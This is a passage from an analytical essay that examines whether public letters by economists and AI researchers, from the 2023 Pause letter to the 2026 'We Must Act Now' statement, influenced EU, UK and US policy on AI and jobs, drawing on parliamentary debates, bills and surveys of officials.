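These four cases cannot show whether letters influence governments. Economists usually write when people are already fighting over a decision, so others are also pressing the government from both sides. If Hoover had vetoed the tariff, the economists would probably have claimed the credit, but Ford and the bankers had also asked him to veto it.

Comparing decisions that had letters with decisions that did not can also mislead. Suppose economists write mostly in support of measures that are unlikely to succeed, and that a letter raises their success rate from 10 per cent to 15 per cent. If other disputed measures succeed half the time, letters will seem to do harm although they help. If economists mostly back measures that are already likely to succeed, letters will seem to help more than they do. Mises Wire counted a letter for a higher minimum wage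 as a win because Congress passed the increase, but Congress might have passed it without the letter.

Even a fair comparison would need far more cases than anyone has collected. A researcher would need nearly 700 letters, and about as many similar disputes without a letter, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent. Beyer and Pühringer found only 68 policy petitions in ten years. Researchers also cannot easily run an experiment, as Schiff and Schiff did with emails, because everyone can read a public letter, which leaves no control group.

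Records of how officials reached a decision are better evidence. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's almost day-by-day account of the 1981 budget, the chancellor had settled on the main tax increases by 25 February, more than a month before the letter appeared. The economists could therefore have influenced only what the government did next. When a letter arrives before a decision, records might show that officials discussed it, but officials may also cite a letter to justify a choice they have already made.

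The best-known letters are also unrepresentative. Free traders still quote the 1930 letter because a trade war followed. Wren-Lewis thinks that Conservative politicians and the Institute of Economic Affairs, the free-market think tank that published Booth's collection, repeated the story that the 364 were wrong until some journalists believed it. Most of the 35 petitions that Hedengren, Klein and Milton collected were not quoted or retold in this way, and any influence they had would be much harder to trace.

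## What the AI letters changed

None of the five main AI letters has clearly changed a decision by a government or a leading developer. But politicians have quoted three of them, often in support of measures the signatories had not asked for. No legislator in Washington or London appears to have cited a fourth, "We Must Act Now", in a speech or a bill in the nearly five months since its release.

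### The Pause letter and the EU AI Act

No leading laboratory announced the six-month halt that the Pause letter demanded, and few of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec had expected one. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, later started his own AI laboratory, xAI, according to Dawn. The closest thing to a pause was Sam Altman's statement to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start within six months. Altman had already criticised the letter, so OpenAI was probably following its own schedule rather than responding to the letter.

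The fullest official response came from 12 Members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the date on the letter, they replied with an open letter of their own, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They belonged to five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative right. The draft act was designed to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT is not built for one particular use. The 12 members promised to add rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", meaning large models that people can adapt to many purposes. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

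The members named the Future of Life Institute's letter and said they shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This was a generous paraphrase, because the letter's central demand was a halt to training, which nothing in their reply supports.

Parliament kept the promise about foundation models. The AI Act, which it approved in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These requirements resemble some of the Pause letter's lesser requests, which included auditing and tracking highly capable systems.

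The evidence that ChatGPT led to these rules is stronger than the evidence that the letter did. In their reply, the Members of the European Parliament attribute their change of mind to the public release and rapid improvement of powerful AI, and mention the letter only afterwards. Fox News reported that a key committee vote on the act had been delayed after a meeting about the disruption ChatGPT was causing. The act had also been in draft for nearly two years, as The Next Web pointed out, and the EU's national governments had added provisions on general-purpose AI to their own version in December 2022, before the Pause letter existed.

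The letter may still have helped the members go further or faster, and it gave them an occasion to announce what they were doing. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023), a regulatory news summary from the same day, led with the demand for a summit and mentioned the new rules second. The 31,810 people who signed the letter had called for a different measure.

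### One sentence in several speeches

The Extinction statement asked governments for nothing specific, and politicians have used its single sentence to support several different proposals.

In Britain, Rishi Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement came out. He quoted its 22-word sentence in a speech on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. But he had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at a meeting on 24 May, before the statement's release, and all three then signed it. Because they could warn the prime minister in person, it is hard to tell what the public statement added, apart from the quotation in his speech.

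Von der Leyen quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. ANSA (2023) reported that she recalled the warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" while proposing a global panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The statement gave her a reason for the proposal that she could read out in a few seconds and attribute to experts. The idea of a panel did not come from the statement, which never mentioned one, and Canada and France had proposed something similar in 2018. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but only two years after the speech and following negotiations among many governments.

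The sentence was still in use two and a half years after its release. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, opened a debate on AI in the House of Lords by quoting part of it. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief, Fairfax wanted the government to do three things:

- recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction;
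- prevent anyone from developing it in Britain;
- champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

Only the first is close to what the 2023 signatories endorsed. Some of them run companies that are trying to build superintelligence and would presumably oppose the other two. Noah Smith refused to sign "We Must Act Now" because he feared something like this.

Two more speakers relied on the statement. Lord Goldsmith, whose speech also appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), quoted it in full along with a line from the Pause letter. He argued that nobody could dismiss the signatories as Luddites. Baroness Ritchie mentioned that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed, and asked what their companies were doing about the risk.

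These three references to the sentence were not independent, and it has lasted partly because a campaign group keeps giving it to politicians. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for help in preparing the speech, and Ritchie mentioned briefings from its advisers.

The minister did not mention the letters in the reply. The minister said the government would continue to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, and personally doubted that one AI bill could cover everything. The only warning the minister took up came from the director-general of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who had spoken of AI systems that may evade human control, perhaps because ministers find the head of their own security service harder to ignore than a list of scientists.

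### The call for a ban on superintelligence

Three weeks later, on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, cited the Superintelligence statement, with its 800 prominent signatories and more than 100,000 others, as evidence of global momentum. Both Hunt and Foster thanked ControlAI.

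Lord Clement-Jones cited another text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he had joined. More than 300 prominent people had launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. He said it included a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support, which is almost exactly the wording of the Superintelligence statement. Politicians who hear about several letters in a few months may confuse them, so counting citations by title would miss some of the letters' influence.

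This debate revealed more about what politicians thought than the earlier one, because Hunt had put a specific measure to them. Of the ten speakers other than the minister, about half wanted a moratorium or a ban. Most of the others thought it could not work. Baroness Neville-Jones would have liked a moratorium but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, considered it unenforceable. Lord Markham argued that a superintelligence project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided halt could hand the technology to North Korea. Dean Ball and Max Tegmark had disagreed about enforcement when the statement came out, and the question was still unsettled three months later.

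Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, promised no new law and would not speculate about one. She pointed to two measures the government had already announced, the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and £15 million for research on keeping AI under control.

The Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures by late July 2026, but they seem to have had no effect on the British government's position. On 16 July a minister again told the Lords that AI was best regulated sector by sector, and that the government would legislate where it saw a need (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

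The Pro-Human AI Declaration has had even less visible effect. The institute's website hides the number of signatures, and no bill, speech or party position is known to cite it. Its organisers made specific demands and had a politically broad coalition. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertisements about AI in five American states, according to Dawn. But fierce critics in the White House accused the institute of "doomerism" that would help China. A declaration aimed at the technology companies was unlikely to win over an administration that saw its main organiser this way.

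EU law already requires labels on AI-generated content, one of the declaration's demands. The European Parliament approved that rule in 2024, two years before the declaration, so it was not a result of the declaration.

### Official silence about "We Must Act Now"

Only one page on an official website in the United States or Britain seems to reproduce part of "We Must Act Now". It is a newspaper's newsletter, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), which came out the day after the statement. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the Extinction statement, reposted it on his congressional site. He may have done so because the newsletter also covers a meeting held by the House Democrats' commission on AI, which he co-chairs.

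For a congressional aide, the interviews in the newsletter were probably more useful than the statement. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, told Guggenheim that the text he had signed was "too weak because it doesn't establish any principle that the government should seek". Acemoglu gave a number, which the statement does not include. He thought AI would definitely be able to do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. The newsletter's opening summary described this as "10 percent job displacement", which is a stronger claim because employers may not replace every worker whose job a machine could do.

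The newsletter also reported that many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in proposing a law on advanced AI before the midterm elections in November, when they expected to win the House. This may explain why nothing happened quickly. One aide asked "why negotiate with yourselves" before knowing what the next Congress would look like. The statement's organisers had told policymakers to act now, but the party probably most open to the message preferred to wait.

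In London, members of the Lords questioned a minister about AI and jobs on the day of the statement's release. None of the 11 speakers in Westminster Brief's *Employment* (2026) mentioned the statement, but this means little because most of them could not have read it yet. None of the ten speakers who discussed AI legislation on 16 July mentioned it either, which is slightly more telling because it had been in the news for three days.

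The White House, the European Commission and international bodies publish so much that a reference to "We Must Act Now" could easily have escaped notice, and officials may have used the statement in private briefings. But earlier letters drew public responses sooner. The Pause letter received a reply from the European Parliament within four weeks. Von der Leyen quoted the Extinction statement after three and a half months, and Foster cited the Superintelligence statement after just over three. "We Must Act Now" had sixteen laureates and wide press coverage, but more time has now passed than any of those responses took, and no comparable response is known.

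### Measures that came before and after

Governments have been working on the economic effects of AI in 2026, and some of that work is close to what the organisers wanted. Given the dates, it would be careless to credit the statement for it.

| Measure | When it became public | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act, US Senate | December 2025 | Collect better data on AI and work |
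| Economy of the Future Commission Act, US Senate | 11 March 2026 | Set up a national commission |
| AI Economics Institute, UK | By 23 June 2026 | Study the effects on jobs and public finances |
| "We Must Act Now" | 13 July 2026 | |
| Tax on AI tokens, US | By 1 September 2026 | Pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act, US Senate | September 2026 | Create a fund for workers, paid for by AI companies |
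| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, US Senate | 23 October 2026 | Extend unemployment benefits |

Better data was among Brynjolfsson's highest priorities, and the first measure in the table would provide it. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Its sponsors, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, promoted it at a Senate hearing on 29 July, 16 days after the statement. The economists don't appear to have prompted the hearing. Banks had introduced the bill seven months before the statement, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) doesn't mention the letter.

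The witnesses at that hearing gave the senators details that the 88-word statement left out. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center wanted standard definitions, which would help because there are five rival measures of exposure. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file, so that officials could see which jobs were shrinking. She also proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. The witnesses supported the organisers' request for knowledge but disagreed with the tone of their warning, since according to Roll Call they mostly played down the danger of mass unemployment.

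Officials elsewhere had also begun to prepare before the economists told them to. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) four months before the statement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of the Lords was already welcoming Britain's AI Economics Institute in a separate debate on 23 June. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows members hearing witnesses five days before the statement, as they finished an inquiry on the subject. Platformer noted on the day of the statement's release that a sovereign wealth fund paid for by AI companies already had support from both American parties.

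The later bills are more tempting to credit to the letters, because they at least came afterwards. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process. The money would pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly as automation spreads. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would set up a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

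One signatory, Gina Raimondo, publicly endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), urging legislators to "begin to act now" to help Americans through the transition. "Act now" is a stock phrase in politics, so its similarity to the letter's title is weak evidence that the letter influenced her. Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who now runs an organisation called RAISE US, would probably have taken an interest in workers without it. Another endorser, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that "many are urging our policymakers" to take disruption by AI seriously, which may refer in part to the July signatories. Neither remark shows that Kelly wrote the bill because of them.

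Senator Ron Wyden's bill is the easiest to explain without the statement. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and pay them for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Wyden justified it by saying that Americans "feel the looming fear of AI job losses", appealing to voters' fears rather than to the economists' statement. He and Michael Bennet, a co-sponsor, had already proposed an overhaul of unemployment insurance in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and later used AI as a new argument for it.

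### How officials take up advice

Experiments suggest that politicians act on research when it gives them something they can do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and placed more value on studies with larger samples. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities ten percentage points more likely to send such letters.

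That is a large effect for a short piece of information, but the conditions were unusually good. Reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without anyone else's approval, and the research had tested that exact measure. "We Must Act Now" describes no tested measure, and a senator could not enact one alone. The Brazilian result therefore supports giving officials specific findings, but it gives little reason to expect much from a general warning.

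Surveys of American local officials support the same conclusion, because many of the officials already shared the warning. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report two surveys of elected officials in counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| Local officials' answers | Share |
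|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, 2022 | 56% |
| AI should be regulated, 2023 | 74% |
| AI will reduce local jobs by 2050 | 48% |
| AI will increase local jobs by 2050 | 17% |
| Retraining would be beneficial | 76% |
| A universal basic income would be beneficial | 24% |
| Feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI | 30% |
| Feel inadequately informed | 52% |

About three years before the economists' statement, nearly half of these officials expected AI to reduce employment in their communities. They were more pessimistic than most economists were in 2026, but many lacked the knowledge to make decisions. Like the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, they much preferred retraining to a universal basic income. If federal politicians think like local ones, the organisers could have asked for retraining without putting many of them off.

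The figures need some caution. Local officials have little say over national policy, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so feeling uninformed may not have troubled them much.

Support for regulation rose between the two surveys, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The letters may have contributed, since the second survey took place after the Pause letter and overlapped with the release of the Extinction statement. But ChatGPT had also appeared between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from other influences. ChatGPT probably did more than the letters to change officials' minds, because officials could try it for themselves.

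### Attention and what officials do with it

Dave Karpf argues that such letters exist to keep the public expecting enormous change from AI. He gives AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence soon threatens humanity, as another example. Events are not following the scenario, he writes, but it served its purpose by keeping people talking. If he is right, the letters led to no action because they were not meant to. That would mean the Pause letter did not fail when no pause followed, and that "We Must Act Now" left out policies deliberately.

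Karpf is right that the letters have produced far more talk than law. Even when legislators take up AI, they are slow to pass laws on it. American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, according to a count cited by Hatz and colleagues. In Congress, the number of proposed bills roughly doubled, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but no comprehensive law resulted.

The official record fits the other half of the theory, that the letters were advertising for the industry, less well. Politicians used the letters to argue for binding rules and a ban on superintelligence, and to question company heads about what they were doing to prevent the catastrophe they had warned of. Successful advertising should have brought subsidies and admiration instead. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that their opponents still use against them. They may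 have gained more from investors than they lost in Parliament, but Karpf would need evidence to show that.

The reply to Karpf is that a letter is meant to attract attention, because officials cannot act on a subject they never discuss and need a respectable sentence to introduce it. Brynjolfsson had this aim. He told The New York Times, as quoted in Platformer, that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously. Success at that aim should be measured by surveying officials, not by counting bills. The survey would ask the same questions before and after a letter, as Hatz and colleagues did by chance in 2022 and 2023, and would also ask whether officials had heard of the letter.

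This defence works best for the Extinction statement, whose organisers wanted to make an awkward subject easier to raise. It works less well for "We Must Act Now", because by July 2026 both parties had already introduced bills on AI and jobs, and senators did not need the backing of sixteen laureates to discuss the subject.

### Short sentences and specific demands

The five letters differ in length, subject, timing and organisers, so comparing them can suggest explanations but cannot settle much.

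| Letter | An early official use | What the official wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Reply by 12 members of the European Parliament, April 2023 | Rules for foundation models and a summit |
| Extinction statement | Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | A global scientific panel |
| Superintelligence statement | Foster's speech in the Lords, January 2026 | International efforts to prohibit superintelligence |
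| Pro-Human AI Declaration | None known | |
| "We Must Act Now" | Newsletter on Lieu's website, July 2026 | Nothing |

A short sentence that makes no demand spreads most widely, because politicians can attach it to almost any proposal. However, the signatories lose control of how it is used. Von der Leyen used the sentence to support a panel of scientists, Fairfax used part of it to support a national ban, and each could claim the backing of the same experts.

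A specific demand gets a clearer answer than a general one. An official who receives a text like "We Must Act Now" can agree with all of it without changing anything. In contrast, the members of the European Parliament had to say which parts of the Pause letter they accepted, and Lloyd had to tell Hunt that the government was not promising a law. Campaigners can learn from such answers. After the January debate, for example, anyone who wanted a moratorium knew that they had to deal with enforcement first.

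The 2026 statement is almost as easy to quote as the Extinction statement, yet nobody in office seems to have quoted it. Its wording may be part of the reason. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" makes a speech more dramatic, whereas "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" sounds like language ministers might already use.

The other likely reason is that nobody is responsible for putting the statement in front of politicians. Four of the speakers in the two January debates thanked ControlAI or mentioned its briefings, and three of those four were among the people who relied on the 2023 and 2025 statements. The organisers of "We Must Act Now" are economists with research to do, and no comparable campaign seems to be working with their text. If one started and legislators then began to quote the economists, that would suggest the briefings matter more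 than the signatories' names. The organisers could test this cheaply by sending the statement, along with one measure that most signatories support, to a random half of congressional offices and comparing what the two halves do.
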